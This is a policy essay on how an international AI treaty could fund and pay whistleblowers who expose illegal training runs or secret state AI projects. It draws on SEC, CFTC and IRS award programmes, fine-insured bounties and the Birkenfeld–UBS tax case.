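**Yearly contributions** fund most international organisations. The United States owes 22% of the United Nations' regular budget and China about 20%. On that scale, the American share of $14 million a year would be a trivial sum, about $3 million, but Congress would have to approve it every year and might refuse after the first award to someone who exposed an American project. Contributions would work better as a single payment when a country joins, with no later vote on how the fund uses the money.

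Deposits secure the money before a state has any reason to refuse to pay, which fines can't do. Suppose the United States and China each deposit $155 million to make up the full $310 million. An engineer exposes a secret Chinese project, the expert panel confirms it and the award is $100 million. The bank pays the engineer out of China's deposit, and China has 90 days to replace the money. If China refuses, the fund still has $210 million. If the secret project is American, the money comes from the American deposit.

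The amount a state forfeits from its deposit should be no larger than the award and its costs. A bigger penalty might deter cheating a little more, but it would make the accused state fight the panel's finding much harder. The deposit also has to stay locked for a few years after a country leaves the agreement, or a government planning to cheat could leave and withdraw its money first.

The reserve is most vulnerable at the bank that holds it, because a government could freeze the account. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, so China would be wary of sending money to a bank in New York or Brussels. Splitting the deposits among banks in several countries would reduce this risk. If three banks each held $155 million, any two could supply the full reserve while a government blocked the third. Other members would have to contribute the extra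 $155 million.

**A levy** of $10 on each $30,000 AI chip would cover the average year's awards if 1.4 million chips were sold. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay victims of tanker spills, are a good precedent. Companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea contribute directly, so a government does not have to find the money in its own budget. But governments still have to report which companies received the oil, and an AI levy would similarly depend on the countries where the chipmakers and their customers are. It would also raise less if the agreement reduced chip sales, so it is better for refilling a reserve than for creating one.

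**Money from a rival state** is available now, as the American rewards for information on Iran show. The accused state can't block it, but a sponsor that wants a trade deal with the accused might withdraw its offer while an engineer is waiting for payment. Passing the money through the treaty body would not make it look neutral if everyone knew that one side had supplied all of it.

**Philanthropy** could start soonest, since a foundation needs no treaty to pay for lawyers or living costs. It is a poor source of large awards, because one payment might use up the whole grant. A donor with shares in one AI developer would also benefit when somebody reported a competitor. Without a treaty clause to protect it, a foundation that paid for secrets from a state laboratory could face prosecution.

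Deposits seem the best basis for a treaty fund, with a levy to cover ordinary awards and philanthropy to pay for legal help in the first years. But governments would resist deposits more than any other source, because each would have to admit that it might be caught cheating.

### Fine-insured bounties

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed fine-insured bounties, which need no public award fund. The law sets a fine for each offence, and the whole fine goes to whoever first proves the offence in court. Everyone who might commit the offence must carry insurance that pays the fine if they can't.

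The insurer then has a reason to prevent violations. Suppose the fine for an illegal training run is $500 million, and an insurer thinks there is a 2% chance each year that somebody will prove a developer carried one out. The annual premium must then be more than the expected cost of $10 million. If the developer lets the insurer monitor its data centres and the chance drops to 0.5%, the expected cost falls to $2.5 million. The developer can save about $7.5 million a year by accepting monitoring that it might have fought if a regulator had demanded it.

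The bounty appeals to an engineer because it is 100% of the fine, compared with 10–30% for an SEC whistleblower. A solvent insurer also guarantees it, and no official can reduce it. But a bounty claimant has to prove the case, while an SEC whistleblower can send in documents and leave the investigation to people who can issue subpoenas.

*Making It Global*, from Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes the idea for AI, describes three ways to apply it across borders. The best would be a global treaty in which countries jointly define the prohibited activities, such as training exceptionally powerful systems without strict safety checks. Failing that, a group such as the United States, the European Union, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia could pass matching laws. Third, one superpower could act alone. The United States could fine anyone who operates within its borders or does business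 with its citizens, wherever the offence took place, much as it already does for foreign bribery. According to the site, international insurers would spread the same safety standards to other countries through their premiums.

This system fails when the violator is a state, because nobody can make a government insure its own secret laboratory. A policy from a state-owned insurer would pay out only if the state were willing. The version in which one superpower acts alone would also leave huge bounties unfunded, because the enormous fines would fall on foreign researchers who had never bought the insurance, and most of them could not pay.

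Extinction Bounties considers armed conflict over such a law very unlikely, partly because it would affect only a few thousand top researchers. The small number is not very reassuring, because those researchers could be among the most valuable people in a rival's military programme. Iran also objected strongly to a $20 million offer that involved no fines. A deposit from each member state is probably the closest a treaty can get to compulsory insurance for governments.

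**Insurers may also refuse the risk**, even for companies. Many legal systems won't enforce insurance against fines for deliberate wrongdoing, so an implementing law would need an exception. The size of the fine is a harder problem. If an illegal training run is worth $10 billion to a developer and there is a 25% chance that somebody proves the violation, only a fine above $40 billion would deter the developer. Few insurers, if any, would cover that for one customer, and a fine that reflected the possible deaths of millions of people would exceed the capital of the whole insurance industry.

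A fine of $500 million is more realistic. It would pay for a very generous award, but most of the deterrence would have to come from prison sentences and the loss of the chips. The fine would also do little about a small research group with eight hidden chips. Such a group would not buy insurance, so nobody would be able to pay a claimant who exposed it.

Abusive claims are the most serious problem when companies do have insurance. A company that pays its own fine loses money by colluding with the person who reports it, but an insured company can break the law, have a friend report it and split $500 million of the insurer's money. The insurer could sue the company afterwards, but a shell company would have no assets left to recover.

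Insurance could also encourage cover-ups. An insurer that discovers a violation by its own customer would lose $500 million if anyone proved it, so it has a reason to keep quiet. An engineer with evidence could demand $400 million for silence, and the insurer would save money by agreeing. Paying for silence is less tempting when many people know about the violation, since each of them could demand the same amount or claim the bounty first.

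Two changes would remove much of the danger. The law could require the developer to deposit the first $150 million of any fine in cash before training a large model, with insurance covering only the rest. It could also limit the claimant's award to that $150 million and send the remainder of the fine to the treaty's award fund. Staging a violation would no longer be profitable, and an engineer seeking hush money would have less to bargain with. The insurer would still have a reason to hide any violation it discovered, so the law would have to require insurers to report violations and cancel the licence of any insurer that did not.

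## Whistleblowers outside the paying country

Even a well-funded programme has to get money to its whistleblowers, some of whom will live under the violator's laws. The SEC has paid whistleblowers abroad since at least 2014, sometimes tens of millions of dollars. But it pays them for reporting breaches of US securities law, usually by companies, and its rules bar awards to employees of foreign governments, who would know most about a secret state project.

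### Tips and awards from abroad

The SEC stopped publishing its count of foreign tips after fiscal year 2021. That year more than 1,350 of its 12,210 tips, or about 11%, came from abroad, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Program 2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2021). Another 36% had no known location or came anonymously through a lawyer. Excluding those, about 17% were foreign. By then the SEC had received 5,044 foreign tips since the programme began, according to Law360's *A Look At SEC, CFTC's Record Year For Whistleblower Awards* (2024).

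For fiscal year 2025, the SEC named Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China as the largest foreign sources of tips but gave no numbers. A percentage would have meant little, because two people sent about 12,000 of that year's 27,000 tips.

The CFTC (2024) received 1,744 tips from 64 countries in fiscal year 2024. The United States accounted for 81% of them, and the United Kingdom was second with 1.1%, or about 19 tips. In fiscal year 2025, most of the 1,697 tips came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, according to Phillips & Cohen's *CFTC's Whistleblower Program Has Collected Over $3.2 Billion Since 2014*.

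The CFTC's whistleblower website received about 5,800 views from China in fiscal year 2024. China was not among the six countries that sent the most tips, so it can't have sent more than about seven tips. Perhaps people there read about the programme and decided not to take the risk, but the page views are weak evidence of that because some of the readers may have been officials or researchers.

Figures for awards are scarcer. About 20% of the people who earned SEC awards in fiscal year 2021 (roughly 22 of 108) lived outside the United States. The SEC's latest report doesn't update that share, and the CFTC does not appear to publish one. For earlier years, the only figure is from Jaeger (2019), who counted at least 13 SEC awards to overseas whistleblowers by July 2019.

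Foreign whistleblowers don't seem less likely than American ones to win awards. They sent about 17% of the tips with a known location and made up about 20% of award winners. The comparison is rough, because people who won awards in 2021 had often sent their tips years earlier.

### Why the SEC can pay people abroad

In 2014 the SEC announced an award of more than $30 million to a foreign resident, its largest at the time and its fourth to someone living abroad. According to National Law Review's *SEC Announces $30 Million-Plus Whistleblower Award*, the SEC reasoned that, wherever the whistleblower lived, the case had enough connection to the United States because the information led to a successful action there under US securities law.

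The same reasoning has since supported much larger payments. On 4 August 2023 the SEC (2023) awarded more than $104 million to seven people, its fourth-largest combined award. They had supplied documents, sat for interviews and identified possible witnesses. Two of them were foreign nationals whose information helped persuade the SEC to open the investigation, according to Orrick's *SEC awards whistleblowers more than $104 million* (2023). The misconduct probably took place outside the United States, though the SEC blacked out much of the published order to protect the whistleblowers.

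An implementing law could use this test for companies. If a developer that sells in the United States broke the American law, an engineer in Toronto or Singapore could earn the same award as one in San Francisco. The test fails for a secret state project, because no American court or regulator would bring a case against it.

### Who may claim

Nationality doesn't affect eligibility for an SEC award, but the whistleblower's employer can. The rule, in eCFR's *§ 240.21F-8 Eligibility and forms*, bars anyone who works for a foreign government or for any "political subdivision, department, agency, or instrumentality" of one, or who worked there when they acquired the information. An employee therefore can't become eligible by resigning before reporting. Giving the documents to a relative to submit doesn't work either, because the rule excludes anyone who obtained information in order to evade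 it.

The word "instrumentality" could cover much more than ministries. A federal appeals court interpreting the same word in the US foreign bribery law asked whether the government controls the organisation and treats its work as a government function. A state AI laboratory would almost certainly meet that test, and a state-owned company that trains models for the military probably would too.

The SEC proposed this exclusion, which Congress had not written into the Dodd-Frank Act. The National Whistleblowers Center (2011) objected that it would silence honest civil servants and employees of state-owned companies, especially in China. The center suggested barring only people whose agencies do work like that of the Justice Department or the SEC, and having the State Department advise on other officials, but the SEC kept the broader exclusion.

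The CFTC's exclusion seems much narrower. It covers employees of foreign regulators and law enforcement organisations, according to FindLaw's *§ 17.165.6 Whistleblowers ineligible for an award*. The table shows how both exclusions apply to people who might know about a secret state AI project.

| Person with evidence | SEC's exclusion | CFTC's exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer at a ministry's laboratory | Barred | Eligible |
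| Engineer at a state-owned developer | Probably barred | Eligible |
| Former laboratory engineer who learned of the project while working there | Barred | Eligible |
| Engineer at a private contractor | Eligible, unless the state controls the company | Eligible |
| Electrician from a private building firm | Eligible | Eligible |
| Inspector at the country's AI regulator | Barred | Barred |

An AI programme should follow the CFTC in excluding the inspector but not the engineer. The inspector's job is to report violations through official channels, and an inspector who could win awards might save up discoveries to sell. No similar reason applies to the engineer. A treaty clause that permits paying the engineer would answer the usual objection that such payments harm relations with the engineer's government.

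### Awards without protection from retaliation

The Dodd-Frank Act lets a whistleblower who loses a job sue for reinstatement and double back pay. US courts have generally refused to apply this protection to jobs abroad, even though the same statute authorises the awards.

In the leading case, a citizen and resident of Taiwan sued Siemens, the German engineering company, for firing him. Justia's *Liu v. Siemens AG* (2014) explains that courts presume a US law applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit found no indication that Congress meant Dodd-Frank's whistleblower protections to apply abroad. It was the first appeals court to decide the question, according to Law360's *Inside 2nd Circ. Ruling On Overseas Whistleblower* (2014), although a federal court in Texas had already reached the same conclusion in *Asadi v.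 G.E. Energy*.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and therefore most of the big American AI developers, agreed in February 2024. FindLaw's *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc* concerns a Canadian who had worked for Oracle's Canadian subsidiary. The court held that neither Dodd-Frank nor the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected him. He argued that he had used Oracle's servers in the United States, but Woodworth (2024), in *Whistleblower Protections Ruled Unavailable Outside US*, explains that the court did not accept this as conduct in the United States. Protection depends mainly on where the employee works and what the employment contract provides. An engineer in London who trains a model on a cluster in Texas would probably lose for the same reason.

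In May 2025 a federal court in Washington, D.C. dismissed another claim by an employee working abroad, this one brought only under Sarbanes-Oxley. The employee had not alleged that US law governed his contract. According to the National Law Review, courts are settling on a simple rule against such claims, though at least one federal court has let a similar case proceed.

Suppose two engineers at the same American developer, one in San Francisco and one in Toronto, report the same illegal training run and lose their jobs. Both could earn the same award. But if the San Francisco engineer could recover $500,000 of their losses under US law, and Canadian law offered nothing similar, the Toronto engineer would need an award about $3.5 million larger to make up for that difference in a programme that pays one claimant in five after seven years.

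The SEC sometimes excuses a late report from someone abroad who may lack whistleblower protection. This is fair to the whistleblower, but the delays the SEC found unreasonable in fiscal year 2021 ranged from about two years to more than five, and an illegal training run could be over long before then.

The drafters of an implementing law could avoid most of this by stating that it protects a developer's workers in every country. They could also require any developer selling in the paying country to write those protections into its employment contracts and let workers enforce them in that country's courts. A worker abroad could then rely on the contract if a judge read the statute narrowly. Neither measure would help an employee of a foreign state, because the state could claim immunity if sued.

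### What MIRI's draft treaty would add

The version of MIRI's draft agreement from If Anyone Builds It protects the people that the SEC leaves out, naming public officials as well as employees, contractors, suppliers and researchers. A member country that mistreats a whistleblower, or reveals a protected identity without authority, commits a separate violation. The table compares the draft with the SEC programme.

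| | SEC programme | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Award | 10–30% of sanctions collected | "Incentives", with no amount |
| Foreign officials | Barred from awards | Protected |
| Retaliation outside the United States | Usually no remedy in US courts | Every member must prevent it |
| Anonymous tips | Through a lawyer | Directly to the treaty body |
| Relocation | Not part of the programme | Asylum, travel documents and safe transit |

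The draft protects whistleblowers who report to any member country or to the treaty body. An engineer in Shanghai could therefore report directly to the US government, and an engineer in California to the Chinese government. This gives whistleblowers more choice, but such a clause would be much harder to negotiate than one limited to the treaty body, because it comes close to legalising espionage.

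Each country must set up its own reporting channel and connect it to the treaty body's system, which could also put whistleblowers at risk. An engineer who used the domestic channel to report a secret state project might be reporting it to the people running the project. The connection should carry tips only towards the treaty body, and whistleblowers should be able to bypass the domestic channel.

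The duty to prevent retaliation also falls on the government with the strongest motive to retaliate. Other members can offer a whistleblower asylum without that government's consent, but they can't make it let the whistleblower leave. It can hold the passports of everyone who works on a secret project.

### Getting an award into a hostile country

Suppose an engineer in a Chinese state laboratory has earned a $10 million scheduled award and still lives in China. The engineer has to report the violation, claim the award and collect the money from abroad. Foreign sailors who report illegal dumping, by contrast, usually arrive in an American port with their evidence, so prosecutors can meet them and courts can pay them there.

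Whistleblowers first need a way to stay anonymous. The SEC accepts anonymous tips only through a lawyer, and whistleblowers must tell the SEC who they are before being paid. A Chinese lawyer could be pressured to name the client. A foreign lawyer would be safer, but the whistleblower would have to find and contact one without leaving a trace. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* suggests an anonymous online platform instead. The platform could give each sender a secret code for claiming the award years later from another country, so that even the treaty body wouldn't know the whistleblower's name until then.

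Once an agency knows a whistleblower's name, it has to keep protecting it. The CFTC received 334 requests for documents from its investigation files in fiscal year 2024, and 52 of the resulting document productions involved information identifying a whistleblower. A treaty body would find this harder, because the accused state would be a member and might have its own nationals on the staff. The body should keep names in a separate file that only two or three people can open.

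Economic sanctions can make it illegal to pay an award. A bank that sends money to Iran or North Korea risks a large American fine. US rules often exempt the official business of the US government and of certain international organisations, such as the United Nations, but an AI treaty body would have to get itself added to these exemptions. Even then, a bank might refuse because one customer's award isn't worth the legal risk. Paying someone in China is easier because most people there face no American sanctions, but a $10 million transfer from abroad would still attract attention.

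An account in a third country is not much safer. More than 100 countries, including China, take part in the Common Reporting Standard. Under it, banks report accounts held by foreign residents, and tax authorities pass the details to the holder's home country. If the engineer put the award in a Singapore bank, the Chinese tax office could receive the engineer's name and the balance. Members of an AI agreement would need to exempt award accounts from these reports or let the treaty body hold the money in its own name.

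**Tax** creates a similar trap at home. China taxes its residents on income from abroad, so the engineer must either declare the award, and reveal it, or hide it and commit tax evasion. Prosecutors could then bring an ordinary evasion charge unrelated to the treaty. The paying country may also tax the award. The United States normally withholds 30% of American income paid to a foreigner abroad, unless a tax treaty sets a lower rate, and it might treat an award from a US programme the same way, leaving the engineer with $7 million. An agreement could make awards from the treaty body tax-free in every member country and, just as importantly, excuse recipients from declaring them.

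**Local secrecy law** need not prevent an award. The SEC's rules exclude information that a US court finds was obtained by breaking US criminal law, but have no matching exclusion for foreign law. The IRS paid Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker, despite Swiss banking secrecy. An AI programme should follow this approach, because almost any useful document from a state laboratory will be a state secret. Whistleblowers in China could still be convicted there even if they qualify for an award.

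### Getting the whistleblower out

US asylum law may not cover an engineer who reports a secret AI project. Applicants normally must be in the United States or at its border, and must show that they fear persecution for a reason such as their political opinions. The National Whistleblowers Center cited 17 appeals court decisions from 2000 to 2010 in support of asylum for foreign civil servants who had exposed corruption, in countries including China, Russia and Ukraine. Despite those rulings, a judge could easily see revealing a data centre's location as a breach of secrecy law rather than a political act like exposing corruption. The asylum promised in MIRI's draft would avoid this argument if each member changed its immigration law to match.

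*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office* recommends S visas, which the United States offers to foreigners with critical information about criminal organisations or terrorism. Congress caps them at 200 a year for informants on crime and 50 for informants on terrorism. A law enforcement agency has to request the visa. It lasts up to three years, though the holder may later qualify for permanent residence. An S visa would suit a witness against a chip-smuggling ring, but a foreign government's laboratory is not a criminal or terrorist organisation in the ordinary sense, so Congress would probably need to create a new category for people who report on one.

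The closest existing route for such an engineer is a law that lets the head of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), together with the Attorney General and immigration officials, admit up to 100 people a year, including family members, as permanent residents for national security reasons. But a government that already regards the engineer as a spy could point to the CIA's role in the visa. Everyone except the accused state would be much better off if the treaty body could request a visa from any member country.

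Timing is difficult too. If inspectors arrive while the engineer is still at work, the state will question everyone who knew about the site. If the engineer disappears first, the state may guess why and start moving the chips. The safest time to report is during a trip abroad with close family, but the state is unlikely to allow many such trips. A programme should therefore make an effort to reach people who have already left the country, such as former employees now working at foreign companies or universities. The SEC's exclusion would deny an award to any of them who learned about the project as government employees.

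### Can the recipient spend it?

The CFTC does not reveal which case led to an award or the exact amount, according to its December 2025 announcement on Mondo Visione. This secrecy protects whistleblowers reasonably well in a large American company, where thousands of people might have sent the tip and a colleague who buys a new house may just have sold some shares.

A Chinese engineer on a government salary would struggle to explain a $10 million award. China lets residents convert about $50,000 of foreign currency a year without documents showing where it came from. At that rate, bringing home the full award would take 200 years, and even the $500,000 converted in the first ten would look odd to anyone who checked. Cryptocurrency would avoid the bank, but the engineer would still have to explain how they paid for what they bought.

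An engineer who never leaves the country may therefore be able to use only $500,000 of a $10 million award. If the engineer sees a 50% chance of getting out and spending all of it, the award is worth $5.25 million on average. Raising the chance of getting out to 90% would increase that average to $9.05 million. Without better relocation, the programme would have to raise the award to $17.6 million to achieve the same average.

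A programme could make waiting easier to accept by holding the money in its own account, adding interest and letting the engineer name an heir. It could also pay a relative who already lives abroad, if the engineer trusts that person with the secret. Cash delivered inside the country should be a last resort, because it requires a courier and gives the police physical evidence.

Announcing an award can also endanger the whistleblower. If only 50 people knew about a laboratory, announcing an award for exposing it would give the state a short list of suspects. The treaty body could instead publish only the total paid over several years for all types of violation, and let a few trusted auditors see the individual payments. Even so, an engineer who emigrates soon after an inspection and buys a large house will not stay anonymous for long. The engineer's safety will then depend mostly on the new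 country's police, while any relatives left behind will still depend on the police in the country the engineer left.

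## The IRS programme and the UBS disclosures

In 2012 the IRS paid $104 million to Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker, despite Swiss bank secrecy. A month earlier he had left an American prison after serving about two and a half years for his part in the scheme he exposed. His case shows that one insider can expose a practice that another country's secrecy law protects. The case also depended on a change in American law made only six months before he came forward.

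### From discretionary to mandatory awards

The older award rule, still part of the US Code's *Expenses of detection of underpayments and fraud, etc* (2018), lets the Treasury pay whatever it considers necessary for detecting unpaid tax or bringing offenders to trial. It gives informants no right to an award, however much money their tips bring in.

In December 2006 Congress added an award that the IRS must pay if a claim meets certain conditions, and created an office to handle the claims. The IRS Whistleblower Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists the conditions. Besides the $2 million minimum in dispute, the information must contribute substantially to a case that brings in money, and if the taxpayer is an individual, their income must have exceeded $200,000 in at least one of the years concerned. The usual 15–30% share falls if the tip mainly repeats public information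 or the whistleblower planned the scheme.

A whistleblower can appeal to the US Tax Court over either the refusal of an award or its amount, whereas SEC whistleblowers usually can't contest the amount. Smaller cases still come under the older, discretionary rule. In fiscal year 2024, these cases accounted for most of the awards but very little of the money.

| Fiscal year 2024 | Mandatory awards | Discretionary awards |
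|---|---|---|
| Number of awards | 21 | 84 |
| Money collected | $457.5 million | $17.2 million |
| Money paid to whistleblowers | $120.5 million | $3.0 million |
| Average award | $5.7 million | $36,000 |
| Share of money collected | 26.3% | 17.4% |

That year the office received 5,660 submissions, which it split into 14,926 claims because it counts each taxpayer separately. It closed 13,221 claims, including many from earlier years, and paid on 5% of them. It found nothing it could act on in 73%, and another 11% raised valid issues too small to justify the staff time. An engineer with photographs of a hidden data centre should have much better odds than 5%, since most tax tips contain far less evidence.

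The IRS (2026) reported that by July 2026 the programme had helped recover more than $8 billion since 2007 and had paid over $1.4 billion in awards. It also said that a new online form had raised submissions to record levels. But more tips are of little use without auditors to follow them up, and the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* reports that enforcement declined in fiscal year 2025 as staff numbers fell.

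Only 189 of the 4,541 people who filed IRS whistleblower claims in fiscal year 2024, about 4%, lived outside North America. One reason may be that claimants must sign their names under penalty of perjury. The IRS treated 152 anonymous claims as ordinary tips, without considering an award. An AI programme could get most of the benefit of a sworn statement by asking for it later, once the whistleblower has reached a safe country.

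Automatic federal spending cuts reduce every IRS award. In fiscal year 2024 they took 5.7%, or about $7 million in total. It makes little sense to treat a whistleblower's share of recovered tax as government spending, and an AI agreement should exempt awards from such cuts.

### What Birkenfeld did for UBS

UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, agreed in 2001 to identify American customers who earned income from US investments, or to withhold tax from them. Many wealthy customers refused both. UBS kept about $20 billion of their money in what its staff called the undeclared business, and earned roughly $200 million a year from it.

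Birkenfeld, an American, worked in this business in Geneva. According to the Justice Department's *Banker Pleads Guilty to Helping American Real Estate Developer Evade Income Tax* (2008), he and his colleagues set up sham companies to hide who owned the accounts. They told customers to put cash in Swiss safe deposit boxes, buy art and jewels abroad, and destroy any records they kept in the United States. Swiss bankers, some carrying encrypted laptops, made about 3,800 trips to the United States in 2004 to discuss accounts with customers, according to court documents cited in the Justice Department's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*.

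Birkenfeld's biggest customer was Igor Olenicoff, a billionaire property developer in California. Birkenfeld helped him hide $200 million in Switzerland and Liechtenstein and evade $7.2 million in tax.

When Birkenfeld left UBS in October 2005, the bank gave him a letter warning that he could face Swiss criminal charges if he disclosed anything about its customers. He kept living in Switzerland, so the threat was serious.

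### What he told the authorities, and when

In June 2007 Birkenfeld spent three days telling the Justice Department how the undeclared business worked, but he would not name his own customers. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (2009), who represented him after his sentencing, wrote that he had repeatedly asked for a subpoena, which would have let him tell the Swiss authorities that he had no choice. The department refused, and in September it also turned down his request for immunity.

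He then went to other parts of the government. The Senate's investigations subcommittee issued a subpoena on 9 October, and two days later he testified under oath that Olenicoff was his largest customer and that the account was undeclared. He met IRS officials the next day and testified to the SEC in November.

The Justice Department had meanwhile begun investigating Birkenfeld. Olenicoff was willing to help, according to The World's *Telling Swiss secrets* (2016). Prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Birkenfeld in May 2008, and he pleaded guilty to conspiracy on 19 June. Within days the department cited his plea when it asked a court to let the IRS demand the names of UBS's American customers.

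In February 2009 UBS admitted helping Americans hide accounts and agreed to pay $780 million. In return, prosecutors promised to drop the charge if the bank reformed. The Swiss financial regulator ordered UBS to hand over some names at once, about 250 according to *UBS Will Disclose Names, Pay $780 Million to U.S* (2009). On 19 August the bank agreed to produce 4,450 more.

Two days later a federal judge in Florida sentenced Birkenfeld to 40 months in prison, 10 more than prosecutors had recommended. He was in prison from January 2010 to August 2012. The IRS granted his award that September, more than five years after he first met with the Justice Department. For most of that time, other bankers who were thinking of reporting knew about his prison sentence but didn't know he would receive an award.

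### Why prosecutors charged him and the IRS paid him

At the sentencing hearing, the lead prosecutor, Kevin Downing, said the department had investigated Birkenfeld because he refused to give details about Olenicoff, and "that is why he was indicted". Downing accused Birkenfeld of keeping quiet so that he could go on helping Olenicoff evade tax. He argued that Olenicoff would have gone to jail if Birkenfeld had named him in 2007.

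His lawyers had a good answer to part of this. The Senate transcript proves that he named Olenicoff three weeks before prosecutors indicted the developer, so he is unlikely to have been protecting him. The Senate had also published the testimony in a report more than a year before the hearing. The lawyers blamed the government for failing to share information between agencies.

Even given the transcript, prosecutors had a sound basis for charging Birkenfeld. He had spent years helping customers evade tax, and he pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that lasted until his indictment, long after he first approached the government. The prosecutors' explanation for seeking prison was much weaker, and it looks worse given how the customers were treated. By late 2009 the department had successfully prosecuted only six of them, while thousands of others could settle by paying.

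Downing himself told the judge that he doubted the government would have discovered the fraud if Birkenfeld had not walked into the Justice Department in 2007, according to the Los Angeles Times (2009).

The IRS gave much the same reason for paying him. In its award report, which Birkenfeld's lawyers released with parts blacked out, the agency described his information as "exceptional in both its breadth and depth" and as the basis for "unprecedented actions" against UBS. The IRS already knew that Americans hid money in Switzerland, but it credited him with revealing behaviour that it had been unable to detect. The award does not contradict his prison sentence, because the IRS was judging what his tip had achieved and the prosecutors were judging what he had done. An engineer who helped build an illegal data centre could likewise be paid by one part of a government for reporting it and prosecuted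 by another for helping to build it.

The IRS blacked out both the award percentage and the amount it was applied to. POGO (2012), a watchdog group, notes that $200 million of UBS's payment settled the SEC's charges. If the IRS counted the other $580 million, Birkenfeld received 18%. If it counted only the $400 million that Investment Executive lists as unpaid tax, interest, penalties and restitution, he received 26%. Both percentages are within the legal range.

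His lawyers, who had an incentive to choose a high figure, credited him with helping to bring in more than $5 billion, mostly from customers. The award was about 2% of that, and the 15% minimum would have been $750 million, so the IRS evidently left most of this money out of its calculation. In 2018 Congress widened the award base to include criminal fines, civil forfeitures and penalties for breaking reporting rules. A banker who exposed the same accounts today could probably claim a share of a much larger sum.

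### How 4,700 names frightened many more people

UBS handed over fewer than 5,000 names, although prosecutors had accused it of helping 17,000 Americans to hide accounts. The IRS increased the effect of these disclosures by offering a deal to customers who came forward before it received their names. The Justice Department's *U.S. Discloses Terms of Agreement with Swiss Government Regarding UBS* sets out the terms as they stood in August 2009. Customers who came forward by 23 September would owe their unpaid tax and interest, a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, and 20% of the account's highest value over six years.

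For an account that held $1 million throughout, the 20% penalty was $200,000. The ordinary penalty for deliberately failing to report a foreign account could be half the account's value for each year, or $3 million over six years, and the customer might also go to prison. Customers did not know who was on the list, so even those whom UBS would never have named had a reason to confess.

Nearly 15,000 Americans came forward in this first round. By 2018, when the IRS closed the main programme, about 56,000 had used it or its successors and paid $11.1 billion. The later rounds covered banks worldwide, so Birkenfeld can't be credited with the whole amount.

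An AI agreement could use the same method. After a tip exposed one hidden cluster, the treaty body could give every other owner of undeclared chips 60 days to declare them and pay a small penalty. Anyone who waited longer would risk losing the chips and paying the full fine. One engineer's report might then uncover clusters the engineer had never heard of. The method suits resellers and companies, which worry that their own staff and suppliers will report them. A government that controls its staff more tightly would be less likely to declare its chips.

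### How much of the change in Switzerland he caused

The 2009 agreement also made it easier for the United States to pursue other banks, because Switzerland promised to consider similar requests about their customers. Wegelin, the country's oldest private bank, pleaded guilty in 2013 and closed. Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in 2014 and paid $2.6 billion. About 80 other Swiss banks together paid more than $1.3 billion in exchange for US promises not to prosecute them.

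Swiss secrecy law also changed. In March 2009, a month after the UBS settlement, the government agreed to help other countries investigate tax evasion. Until then it had helped only with outright fraud. Since 2018 Switzerland has also shared foreign customers' account details under the Common Reporting Standard.

Birkenfeld deserves most of the credit for the case against UBS, since both the IRS and the prosecutor who sent him to prison agreed that his information was important. Olenicoff might eventually have led investigators to some of the same accounts, because he was already negotiating a plea with prosecutors in California, but as a single customer he could not have described how the whole business worked.

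The changes in Swiss law had several other causes. An informant had already sold customer records from a bank in Liechtenstein to German intelligence, reportedly for more than €4 million, and the resulting tax raids in February 2008 embarrassed banks across the region. The financial crisis then left governments short of revenue, and in April 2009 G20 leaders threatened sanctions against tax havens. UBS was also weak and had needed a rescue from the Swiss state in October 2008. In 2010 the US Congress passed a law imposing a 30% tax on many American payments to foreign banks that won't report their American customers.

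Switzerland would probably have given up much of its banking secrecy in the following decade even without Birkenfeld. His disclosures seem to have brought the change forward and given the United States a specific bank to threaten, which is still a large effect for one person.

The Liechtenstein case is also a precedent for paying an informant without waiting for a fine, because Germany bought the records before collecting any tax from the people named in them.

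Since 2015, someone who breaches Swiss bank secrecy for money has faced up to five years in prison, compared with three for other deliberate breaches. Switzerland thus increased the penalty for roughly what an award programme encourages. A government that feared AI awards could likewise increase the penalty for its engineers who leak for money, unless the agreement prohibited it.

### Who could put the same pressure on a secret AI project?

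Birkenfeld gave the United States information, but the account holders' names came from UBS, which the United States had to persuade to break Swiss secrecy. The bank had a large American business and needed access to dollars, and a criminal conviction could have destroyed both. Its undeclared business earned only about $200 million a year, so it was easy to give up.

Switzerland also had a reason to cooperate. The state protected the practice but did not run it, and the collapse of the country's largest bank would have been a national disaster. A Swiss court blocked part of the handover in January 2010, but parliament approved the agreement a few months later so that the handover could go ahead.

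A secret AI project might have no equivalent weak point. The table considers who could threaten its owner.

| Owner of the project | Who could apply pressure | Means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with foreign customers | Countries where it sells | Closing their markets to it | Its own government may protect it |
| Small state that imports its chips | The United States and Taiwan | Stopping chips, repairs and software | Chips already delivered keep working |
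| China | The United States, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands | Restrictions on chips, chipmaking machines and banks | Many restrictions already apply, and China can retaliate |
| United States | China and the countries that make its chips | Restrictions on rare earths, chips and market access | Several of these countries rely on American military protection |

The developer with foreign customers is the closest match to UBS. If an engineer showed that the developer had carried out an illegal training run, the countries where it sells could demand its computing records as a condition of staying in their markets. Its home country might forbid it to hand them over, as Switzerland initially did. But if the company stood to lose most of its revenue by refusing, its government would have a strong reason to make an exception.

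The United States would have similar power over a small state that had bought its chips from American companies. It could refuse to supply the next generation, which would matter to any government that wanted to keep up. A refusal would do less to stop a project that already had all the chips it needed.

China is harder to pressure because the United States has restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022, so threatening to impose those restrictions would achieve nothing. If an agreement relaxed them in exchange for inspections, China could lose that access again if an engineer exposed a hidden project. But the agreement would also give China more chips to hide, so the restrictions would have to be relaxed gradually.

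A secret American project would be the most difficult case. The United States could put enormous pressure on a Swiss bank partly because nobody could put the same pressure on the United States. China processes about 90% of the world's rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and could restrict their supply. Taiwan could stop supplying chips, but would be unlikely to cut off the country it relies on for defence.

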